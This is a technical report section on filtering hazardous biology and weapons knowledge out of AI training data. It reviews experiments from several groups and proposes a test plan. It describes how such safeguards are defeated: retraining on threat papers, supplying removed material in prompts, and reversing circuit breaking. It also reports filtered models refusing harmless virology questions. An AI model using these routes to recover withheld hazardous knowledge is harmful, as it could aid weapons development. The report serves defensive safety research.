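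He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or given the models extra safe material afterwards, since either could affect how much scientific knowledge the models lost. In EleutherAI's project, replacing the flagged documents with general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A team that skipped this step could blame filtering for losses that were easy to avoid.

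Wei's judgement that sufficient filtering would make a model too much less useful for biology is also a forecast, because he described what such filtering "likely would have required" rather than results from a model Anthropic had built. The forecast is plausible, since ordinary microbiology overlaps heavily with the hazardous kind, but it is weaker evidence than his report that the narrow filter had little effect.

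Anthropic's published experiment had seemed more promising, because the filter did little damage to the model's other abilities. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that keeps two thirds of its knowledge could still help someone dangerous. They may also describe different models and tests.

Comparing narrow and broad filters could in principle show whether the narrowly filtered models were inferring answers from ordinary biology, since removing ordinary biology should then have lowered their scores a lot. But a broader filter also catches hazardous documents that a narrow one misses, and removing those would also lower scores. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to remove the missed documents while keeping ordinary biology, and then do the reverse. "Mixed results" is also hard to interpret without the scores. Broad filtering might have worked on factual questions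 but not practical tasks, or in small models but not large ones.

A comparison like this on small models would be cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so for a model with 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens:

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²² operations

A good AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so one training run needs about 12,500 chip-hours, or $25,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Results from small models would not be conclusive for Claude, but they would answer most of O'Brien's questions.

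O'Brien also suggested a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer could train one model on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy further on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered users such as biologists. This would not work for open weights, because anyone who obtained the second model could pass it on.

### Filters in released models

Less is known about filtering in the models that companies have released. A participant in the online discussion of Jerry Wei's post said that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material from Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the threshold at which its policy requires stricter safeguards, but that the filtered model was not conclusively below it. This account is second-hand, though Anthropic did release Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

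Even if the account is right, a threshold is a poor way to measure how well a filter works. A very capable model can lose half of its hazardous knowledge and stay above the threshold, while a weak model can be below it without any filtering.

OpenAI has been more explicit about using a filter. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the company's documentation for its open-weight model of August 2025. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. It has therefore used these filters on at least two generations of models, one closed and one open.

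That statement describes what OpenAI left out, not what the model failed to learn. Eisner's and Cahapay's definitions of the null curriculum differ in the same way. The filter evidently left plenty of ordinary science in place. The open-weight release included gpt-oss-20b, which later learned to name new crystalline materials in the experiments on discovery. Nobody would want a filter to prevent that, but it confirms that an open model can still be good at chemistry after its training data has been filtered for CBRN content.

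Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies have the resources for experiments like hers but avoid revealing pretraining details. She attributed this to competition and to fear of copyright claims. O'Brien has written that "negative results" from OpenAI are hard to reconcile with the encouraging ones from EleutherAI and Anthropic. He did not identify the OpenAI results, so they are weak evidence against experiments with published scores.

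### Viruses left out of a genome model

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Anyone can download it, so its developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe how they and their colleagues tested this exclusion with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. (This is Boyi Wei, not Anthropic's Jerry Wei.)

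One of the evaluations measured how well the model predicts viral sequences. It used perplexity, which is calculated from the same loss that drives training:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each letter equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always certain of the right letter has a perplexity of 1. Evo 2 initially had a higher perplexity on the excluded viruses than on the kinds of harmless DNA in its pretraining data, so in this respect the exclusion worked.

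The gap closed after the team trained the model further on related viruses. The model generalised, improving on a type of virus that was not in the new material. This suggests that a filter would achieve little if it removed one dangerous species but kept its close relatives. Evo 2's developers were therefore right to exclude a whole group instead of a short list of species.

The team's other main finding required no further training of Evo 2. The researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that converts the model's internal activity into predictions about the effects of mutations in viruses. These predictions were about as accurate as those from ESM2, a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Wei and colleagues conclude that excluding data had not really kept the dangerous knowledge out of Evo 2.

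That conclusion goes further than the evidence. ESM2 is not an unfiltered version of Evo 2, since it was trained on proteins and the version used has 650 million parameters, while the Evo 2 model has 7 billion. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have done much better than either, which would mean the filter removed a lot. Some of the accuracy may also have come from the examples used to fit the probe. The team could test this by fitting the same probe to a model with random parameters, which has learned no biology.

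The predictions were also poor. Wei and colleagues report that their correlation with the laboratory results was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, and consider this far too low for reliable misuse. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the results. The team had data on disease severity only for influenza A, so the model's predictions of severity for other virus families remain untested.

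Inference plausibly explains the weak signal that survived. Viruses build their proteins from the same components as the cells they infect, and a mutation that stops a protein from folding properly tends to do damage in either. A model can learn much of this from the proteins of bacteria, plants and animals. The filtered protein models support this explanation, since they kept improving on viral proteins as they got larger, though more slowly than the unfiltered models.

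Filtering could miss some data here too, although genomes are much easier to filter than web pages because databases usually label them by species. The missed data could be inside the retained genomes. About 8% of human DNA consists of remnants of retroviruses that infected our ancestors, and a filter that discards virus genomes will not remove them. To test whether Evo 2 learned anything from these remnants, a developer could mask them as well and see whether the predictions got worse.

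Genome models may be the best place to run a full comparison, because the labels would let a developer loosen the filter by known amounts. But the comparison would also require an unfiltered model, which Evo 2's developers decided not to build. Whoever trained it would have to keep the weights secret, so other scientists could check the published scores only by asking for access.

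## Supplying the missing material after training

A pupil whose school skips a subject can still look it up in a library. Similarly, users can give a filtered model the missing material through the prompt, a search engine or further training, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Filtering the pretraining corpus can't prevent this, but it affects how much work the user has to do.

### Why tests should separate supply from inference

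A document in the prompt helps the model only while it remains in the prompt. With a search tool, the model also has to work out what to search for and recognise a useful page. Further training changes the model's parameters, so the knowledge stays in that copy and is available to anyone who receives it.

Each case calls for a different remedy. If a filtered model infers an excluded fact from ordinary biology, the developer can remove more of the ordinary biology from the training data. If the model found the fact on a website, removing more biology would make the model less useful without blocking its access to the website. The developer would have to restrict the search tool instead, which is possible when the model runs on the company's own servers but not when someone else runs it on their own computer.

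Suppose a filtered model answers 30 of 100 questions without tools and 80 with a search engine. Testers need to report both scores, along with the unfiltered twin's scores under the same two conditions. A tester who reports only the 80 might conclude that the filter failed to remove the knowledge, while reporting only the 30 might lead to approval of a model that hardly anyone will use without search.

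A user can also provide some of the facts and leave the model to infer the rest, and models often reason better about facts in the prompt than about facts from training. Further training can also restore abilities that the new data doesn't cover. Evo 2, the genome model, improved on a type of virus that was missing from its new training data. Testers therefore need to record what they gave the model and check whether that material contained the answer.

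### The open-book experiment

*Deep Ignorance* tested the simplest way to supply the missing material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers labelled as relevant to biological threats. Experts were meant to know the answers already, while other people were meant to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test both closed-book and open-book, with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

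The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly as well as the unfiltered twin on the open-book test. EleutherAI's article on *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because models do best when they can combine the passage with their own background knowledge.

The filter had therefore removed knowledge of the subject without damaging the general skill of reading about it, as the team wanted. A company could then supply the missing texts to approved users, but for the same reason, filtering can't stop someone who already has the right document. The closed-book scores are also mild evidence that the filtered models couldn't derive the answers from the ordinary biology they had learned, at least when they had to choose one immediately.

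The open-book test was easy because every abstract contained the answer and nothing misleading. EleutherAI compares this to a search engine with perfect retrieval. A real search returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a serious project would involve many documents, not one paragraph. These small models might have performed badly under those conditions. Current AI agents would probably perform much better because they can run dozens of searches and compare the results.

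The team also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model after pretraining so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes text on a forbidden subject. These models did badly on the open-book test even though the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking therefore covers a weakness of filtering, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood further training followed by an open-book test.

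### Training the knowledge back in

To test how well filtering resists further training, the team trained its models twice through on the WMDP-Bio team's full set of threat-related papers, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters). The WMDP-Bio exam questions were drawn from these papers, so they were close to ideal training material for the exam.

The filtered models' scores rose but remained noticeably below those of the matching unfiltered model. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking regained its original score after a little of the same training. Other researchers had found that safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps, which is why the team describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant.

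The difference was even clearer when the team trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. General articles could hardly have taught a model that much specialised virology, so the model with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along. Further training can help testers tell a model that lacks knowledge from one that merely fails to express it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports a similar contrast. GRAM, a method that confines hazardous knowledge to removable parts of a model, resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, whereas unlearning after training was easy to reverse.

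The filtered model's scores did rise with further training, so the University of Oxford (2025) overstated these results when it wrote in a press release that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after such training. EleutherAI chose the word "resistance" over "robustness" because it expected that enough good data would overcome the filter. It hoped that resistance would be sufficient against people who can't get much data.

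Computing power is a minor obstacle. Each training run took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. The team acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not a lot and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

The team expected data to be the bottleneck. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and exams, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect than their fairly harmless substitute. But that sum included writing the exams, and the papers in the datasets came from a public database. Much of the remaining cost is expert labour, which AI may make cheaper. Nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

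### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering has no effect on what a model learns about the subject from missed documents or related fields. Glarou and Jaggi designed DETER to push against that learning. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the test subject, and they removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of their corpus. They then used some of the removed documents as negative examples. Most training steps worked as usual, but after every 50 the program added one that did the opposite:

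ordinary step: change the parameters to lower the loss on retained text

suppression step: change the parameters to raise the loss on medical text

Pretraining made the model worse at predicting medical text while it kept learning everything else. The model also got worse at predicting medical papers and exam questions that were not among the documents used for suppression.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained each finished model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. "Unlearning" in the table means RMU, a common method they applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

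| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER became much harder to undo as the models grew, although Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest one. Document filtering became slightly easier to undo. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the difference between the two methods at the two larger sizes is too big to dismiss.

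Every model in the comparison eventually caught up, and the amounts of text needed were still small. The largest model needed about 16 papers after document filtering and about 340 after DETER, assuming papers of about 6,200 tokens, the average in EleutherAI's collection. Even 340 papers is only 0.01% of the text the model read in pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery differently from EleutherAI, which helps explain why 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering in their experiment when EleutherAI's filtered models withstood 300 million. EleutherAI counted correct exam answers, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. Their unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so it wasn't especially good at the style of journal articles either. A filtered model could probably catch up with it largely by picking up that style, without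 learning much medicine. The ratio of 20 is a fair comparison between methods under one measure, but the token counts don't show how quickly someone could restore a useful skill.

How little a model knew before retraining was a poor guide to how much text it would need to relearn the material. At 521 million parameters, the model with unlearning did slightly worse than the DETER model on medical questions, with a loss on the correct answers 5.10 above the unfiltered model's, against 4.79 for DETER. Yet it needed only about a tenth as much text as the DETER model to regain its ability to predict medical papers, so a developer who ran only a closed-book exam would have chosen the weaker safeguard.

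DETER did limited damage to other subjects. In the largest model, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token filtering. DETER's lead over token filtering in resisting relearning did not last. When Glarou and Jaggi kept training the two largest models well past the point of catching up, DETER and token filtering ended level on medical exam questions, though both still resisted better than document filtering. The experiments tested only relearning, so they don't show whether a DETER model could answer a medical question with the relevant paper in its prompt.

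### Whether a model adds anything to a search engine

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues conceded that a search tool could give a filtered model what the filter had removed. But they argued in a footnote that the model would then add little, because a person could use the same search engine directly.

The argument concerns the difference the model makes:

added help = what a person achieves with search and the filtered model − what the same person achieves with search alone

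A model that only finds a page and repeats it adds almost no help, and many chatbots of the time did little more than that. An agent can also choose which papers matter, explain them, combine their findings, draw up a plan and revise it when something goes wrong. Judge Warren made a similar point in the *Progressive* case about the expertise needed to use public information.

O'Brien withdrew the argument in autumn 2026. He wrote that he had based it too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He already knew how to program, yet he was getting enormous help from a group of Claude agents that ran his experiments around the clock. If agents help skilled people that much, it is not very reassuring that a person could do the work unaided.

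He also thought his earlier work had made filtering look too good. He wrote that filtering does prevent learning, but that the paper should have stressed that it is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can train them further or put the missing material in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, though another participant in the discussion had seen little sign of this. O'Brien mentioned the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which sounded more impressive than the measured effect justified.

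His reassessment is persuasive about the original argument, which took the weakness of 2025 chatbots for granted, but it is weaker evidence about how much a filtered model would help with biology. O'Brien's example is one programmer's experience, and code is much quicker to check than a laboratory result. A filtered model might also search badly, because it would know less about which terms to look up and which papers to trust.

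The open-book experiment can't settle this, because it had no human participants. A better study would give volunteers a harmless but difficult biology task and divide them at random into three groups: one with only a search engine, one with search and a filtered model, and one with search and the model's unfiltered twin. The gap in performance between the first two groups would measure the added help in the formula above, and the gap between the last two would measure how much protection filtering still gives when users have search.

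### Filtering as one layer among several

*Deep Ignorance* recommended filtering as one part of defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone.

A commenter on Jerry Wei's post about Anthropic's filtering experiments objected that even with a perfect filter, a model that can search the web and reason about what it finds can still obtain the dangerous knowledge. To prevent that, a developer has to train the model not to misuse its tools or monitor it while it works, and a developer who can do either reliably doesn't need the filter.

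The weak point of this objection is the word "reliably", because classifiers that screen requests miss some of them. A model that lacks the knowledge is less useful to whoever gets through. If two safeguards each fail against 10% of attackers, and the failures are independent, only 1% of attackers defeat both. But if the same skilled 10% can defeat either safeguard, the second adds no protection. Combining further training with an open-book test defeated every defence the EleutherAI team tried, which suggests that this overlap is a real problem with determined attackers. Using several safeguards helps more against people who would give up after typing a few questions.

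Open-weight models can have fewer layers of protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which O'Brien co-wrote, notes that users can trivially switch off any screening software that comes with a downloaded model. It concludes that people with enough data and training can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can only hope to make this difficult enough. The choice of training data is one of five areas it identifies for work, along with training methods that resist tampering, tests that include tampering, releasing models in stages, and tracking what happens to them after release.

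The same paper reports that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. This may be the negative result from OpenAI that O'Brien mentioned without details.

O'Brien still expects aggressive filtering to work for a time. He thinks a robust solution would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the hazardous material later and from reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. No method described here does both. DETER delays relearning but has not been shown to affect how a model uses material in its prompt. Circuit breaking does interfere with that use, but a little further training removes the effect. O'Brien thinks progress depends more on new science than on scaling up known techniques.

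Risks that emerge after release are also harder to fix in open-weight models. A company can withdraw or patch a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and gpt-oss-120b alone had more than 3 million downloads a month. The search tools and agent software around a released model also keep improving. A filtered model that at release gave an attacker little beyond what a search engine provides could therefore become more useful later, without anyone retraining it.

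## Deciding whether to rely on exclusion

Filtering removes harmless text along with hazardous text, and users can partly undo its protection. Before relying on it, a developer should find out how much harmless text the filter removes and how much hazardous knowledge the model can still work out. Other methods restrict hazardous knowledge without removing it from the training data.

### What filters remove by mistake

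Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters used to clean web text before training: a blocklist of slurs, a blocklist of sexual terms, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The team ran them on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students judged a sample of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart.

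The filters also let through text that the students would have removed, such as an advertisement for cannabis sweets. The team ran MD-Judge, a program that screens chatbots' answers, on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. It rated 2,948 of them as toxic or demeaning, the kind of text that three of the four filters are meant to catch.

The mistakes fell unevenly across groups. The list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about other people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. These are shares of the sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't show how much of all the text about each group the list would remove. The team deliberately over-represented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure probably overstates how often a reader would object to a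 filter's decision.

None of these filters targets information about weapons, but EleutherAI's filter also began with a word list, and word lists ignore context whatever their subject. A biology filter would make different mistakes. If its list included disease names, the corpus might lose much of the health reporting from countries that have had outbreaks. A developer could check for this by reading a random sample of the removed documents and counting the places, languages and subjects they cover.

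A narrower filter would make fewer such mistakes. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous biology, recommends that developers exclude only a tiny share of topics, those with the highest risk, from training and keep a broad range of related biology. But Anthropic's narrow filter had little effect on what its models could do, so the filter that makes the fewest mistakes may also be the least useful.

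General exams can fail to show how much exclusion weakens a model in related subjects. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained, removing medical documents raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44 but on general-knowledge questions by only 0.03.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such gaps in models after unlearning. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the text that the models were supposed to forget. A judge rated an unlearned model's answers 1 out of 10 on as many as 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. The team also trained a program to find unrelated questions that the models failed. The figure for those questions was 98.7%, but it means little because the team kept only the ones with the worst answers. Filtering should do less damage than unlearning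 because it doesn't disrupt a finished model, but a developer could still check for gaps by putting similar questions to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

### Whether a model must know a hazard to refuse it

Developers want a filtered model to recognise dangerous requests even though it can't answer them. Studies of toxic language suggest that filtering makes this harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it recognised toxic language. It also produced more toxic language itself but, up to a point, this became easier to suppress.

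Li and colleagues suppressed toxicity by "steering", which means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes. On a scale from 0 to 100, weak steering reduced the toxicity of a model trained on clean text from 41.4 to 36.3. For a model trained on 10% 4chan text, it reduced toxicity from 49.5 to 16.3. They think that a model represents a rare concept with directions it also uses for unrelated concepts, so steering can't isolate it. The benefit of including 4chan text shrank when its share rose above 10%. The benefit was also tiny with ordinary fine-tuning, which left the clean-text model at 39.3 and the 4chan model at 37.6.

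*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the opposite for medicine, where removing medical tokens made refusals easier to teach. The results are compatible because the filtered model could refuse questions that contain unfamiliar words, whereas insults usually use familiar words.

However, refusing whatever looks unfamiliar is crude. Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could sort text by subject using the filtered models' internal activity. The classifier separated medicine from everything else almost as well as it did with the unfiltered models, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes virology could therefore probably teach the model to refuse all virology questions, but would have trouble teaching it to answer a question about vaccines and refuse one about weapons.

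The effects of filtering support Eisner's claim that ignorance is not a neutral void. A model trained on filtered data loses the distinctions within a subject, and its users are worse off when it refuses harmless questions.

Relying on exclusion also requires someone to choose which subjects to exclude. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same filters can suppress politically unwelcome information, and it cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies build keyword lists for that purpose. Filtering a public dataset also affects the models other developers train on it, perhaps without their knowledge. These concerns are a good reason to publish which subjects a filter targets and how much it removes, but they don't justify leaving weapons data in.

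### Putting the knowledge in removable modules

Instead of deleting hazardous text, a developer can try to control where in the model the knowledge ends up. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject:

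layer output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · virology(*x*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

Ordinary text trains the core. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses the core and the virology module together to predict the next word, but most of the learning goes into the module. In the main experiment, each batch of virology text always changed the module and had a 50% chance of also changing the core. A higher chance makes the model better at virology but lets more of the knowledge spread outside the module. After training, the developer can switch a module off or delete it.

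The team built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run provides 2⁴ = 16 combinations, whereas filtering needs a new run for each. With a module off, the models predicted text on its subject about as badly as models trained on filtered data, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM also resisted retraining, but the team tested this with only half a million tokens, and a serious attacker could use far more.

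GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The team measured this with a ratio:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss / its full training

A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. When half the training data had no labels, filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects and GRAM left 0.60. A filter has to treat an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM trains every module on unlabelled text, but the team suspects the module already specialising in virology learns most of what such a paper teaches.

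GRAM would help with documents that a classifier misses, but it wouldn't stop a model from inferring hazardous knowledge. The core of a GRAM model is trained on the same ordinary biology as a filtered model and can presumably infer the same things from it. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. The researchers also don't know how refusal training or other later stages would affect the separation. Anthropic warns that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. When Anthropic announced the results, it had not used GRAM in any Claude model.

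### Marking the knowledge instead of removing it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) do the reverse of filtering. They teach the model the hazardous material and also when not to use it. Their method, token inoculation, further trains a finished model on 5,000 of the WMDP-Bio papers, with a marker in front of each sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions, using examples that give the real answer after the marker and a refusal where there is no marker. The company running the model never inserts the marker for public users, so the model normally refuses to answer their hazardous questions.

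The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters that wrote answers in its own words.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless virology questions refused | Harmless virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 0.4% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Token inoculation | 87.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

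Token inoculation made the model's refusals more selective than ordinary refusal training did, though the model still refused nearly a third of the harmless questions. It also cut the model's score on the multiple-choice WMDP-Bio test from 79.2% to 17.9%. Refusals count as wrong answers, so the score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing, and it reflects the model's refusals rather than its knowledge.

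In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the share of marked training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. The models that kept more hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a correlation of 0.54 across 24 models). This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtered models draw poor distinctions within a subject. A model seems to need some knowledge of a subject to refuse only the hazardous questions about it, though it can learn to refuse the whole subject without that knowledge.

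The drawback is that the knowledge stays in the model. Typing the marker into a question did not give access to it and made refusals slightly more common. But someone with the weights could insert the marker where the company would, so the method alone can't protect an open-weight model.

The scoring program relies on keywords, so it will miss some hazardous sentences. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which covers a related method that uses written prompts instead of a marker, suggests that such misses matter more than false alarms. A measure of how often the unwanted behaviour leaked out rose from about 22 to 30 when 5% of the unwanted examples lacked the prompt, and to 59 when half lacked it. Wrongly adding the prompt to half of the harmless examples made little difference. A developer still can't mark everything, because Lee and colleagues found that marking too broadly made the model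 worse at harmless virology.

### Giving access to vetted users

Some people have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting a model's answers by risk and requiring stricter checks for riskier ones. Basic biology would need no check, gene-editing protocols would need proof of identity, and the most sensitive topics would need an official biosafety certificate. Identity checks cost under $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests.

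Such checks would also make it harder to split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, because the parts would need a check too. But the proposal is untested. It would link people's names to sensitive questions, and researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could lose access.

A company could enforce the checks with the pair of models that O'Brien suggested, one filtered for the public and one retrained for approved users. A cheaper option would be to store the removed papers in a restricted database that the filtered model could search only for approved users. EleutherAI's open-book experiment suggests that this would work well, at least for simple questions. The company could update the papers or withdraw someone's access without retraining the model, but it couldn't take back anything that person had already copied.

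The methods differ most in what they expose if someone steals the weights:

| Method | Where the hazardous knowledge is | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Only what the model inferred or learned from missed documents | The same |
| GRAM | Mostly in separate modules | Everything, unless the company deleted the modules from that copy |
| Token inoculation | Throughout the model | Everything |
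| Second model for approved users | In the second model | Everything, if the thief takes the second model |
| Restricted database | Outside the model | The same as with filtering, unless the thief also copies the database |

None of these methods stops a model from deriving hazardous knowledge from ordinary science, so a developer has to test for that whichever method it chooses.

### A test plan

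None of the filtering experiments described so far tested recall and inference separately in the same model. The plan below combines methods from several of them and is not an established procedure.

1. Set the pass mark before training anything, since it is tempting to decide afterwards that whatever the model scored is good enough. The rule might be that no more than 10% of the unfiltered twin's ability may survive on any type of question, even at the top of the margin of error.
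2. Choose a harmless subject to stand in for the hazardous one, so that the testers can publish their questions without publishing a guide to weapons. For chemistry, textile dyes might do. The subject should resemble the real hazard in how much of it follows from general science, or the results won't carry over.
3. Filter the subject out of the corpus and train a model on the rest. Train an unfiltered twin on the same number of tokens. Scores vary from run to run, so several pairs would be better than one.
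4. Write separate sets of questions for recall, derivation and new observation. Recall questions ask for facts that appear in the removed documents and that the retained ones don't imply. For each derivation question, an expert first writes out how the answer follows from retained documents. Observation questions concern experiments more recent than the corpus, so neither model can have read the results.
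5. Vary the reasoning time, from an immediate answer to several hours with many attempts.
6. Train further versions of the filtered model, each without one neighbouring subject, but leave in any target documents that the filter missed. If the derivation score falls, the model was probably using that subject to work out the answers.
7. Compare people who attempt a task in the stand-in subject with only a search engine and people who also have the filtered model.

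Step 6 could require many training runs, but software might reduce the number. *Bergson* (2026) describes a program that estimates how much each token of training data contributed to a model's score. Its developers trained EleutherAI's strongly filtered model further, mostly on papers about biological threats, and used the program to trace its performance on the robust WMDP-Bio questions. Filtering out the tokens the program identified raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, about 21 times as much as filtering out random tokens. But these papers directly covered the subject of the questions, and it may be harder to trace an inference back to ordinary biology.

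### A worked example

Suppose a team follows the plan using four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score 25%. All the scores in the table are invented.

| Questions | Unfiltered twin | Filtered model | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 26% | 1/55 = 2% |
| Derivation, immediate answer | 70% | 35% | 10/45 = 22% |
| Derivation, long reasoning | 70% | 55% | 30/45 = 67% |
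| New observation | 26% | 25% | Not meaningful |

The filter worked as designed. The filtered model lacks almost all the facts that it could have learned only from the removed documents, so a more accurate classifier would hardly help. But it can work out many of the other facts, and with time to reason it scores two thirds as far above chance as its twin. The last row is a check on the exam. If either model had scored well above chance there, the wording might have given answers away, or the model might have estimated the results from similar measurements.

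A single exam would have hidden most of this. If the team had used equal numbers of recall and derivation questions and required immediate answers, the filtered model would have scored 30.5% and the twin 75%, giving a surviving share of 11%, just above the pass mark.

The estimates are also uncertain because each set has 400 questions. The true surviving share for recall could be as high as about 10%, so even that result barely passes. For derivation with long reasoning, the share could be anywhere from roughly 54% to 79%, which fails by a wide margin.

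The team should also report the raw scores. If long reasoning had raised the twin's score too, say to 85%, the surviving share would be 50% instead of 67%, even though the filtered model would be just as capable.

On these results, the developer should not rely on filtering to withhold anything that the model can derive. If step 6 shows that the model derives most of the answers from one narrow subject, the developer could remove that subject as well and measure how much less useful the model becomes to chemists. If the model draws on the whole of organic chemistry, a wider filter would make it useless to chemists, and the developer needs a different safeguard.

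If the model runs on the company's own servers, that safeguard could be a program that monitors the model's reasoning. Rathi and Radford point out that filtering helps the monitor, because a model that has to reason at length about a forbidden subject produces much more text to examine. A developer who plans to release the weights has no such safeguard and should assume that users will get whatever the model can derive.

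The recall result is still valuable if the real hazard depends on facts of that kind. A ten-step project can fail because of one measurement that the model has never read and can't derive. Specialists would have to judge confidentially how many steps of the real project depend on such measurements, since they can't learn this from a test on dyes. If several steps do, and users can't easily look the measurements up, filtering is worthwhile despite the 67%.

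Step 7 shows how much the derivations matter in practice. If people do no better with the filtered model than with a search engine alone, its ability to derive the answers adds little danger. If they do much better, the developer should treat the model as able to help with the real hazard, even though it wasn't trained on the documents.
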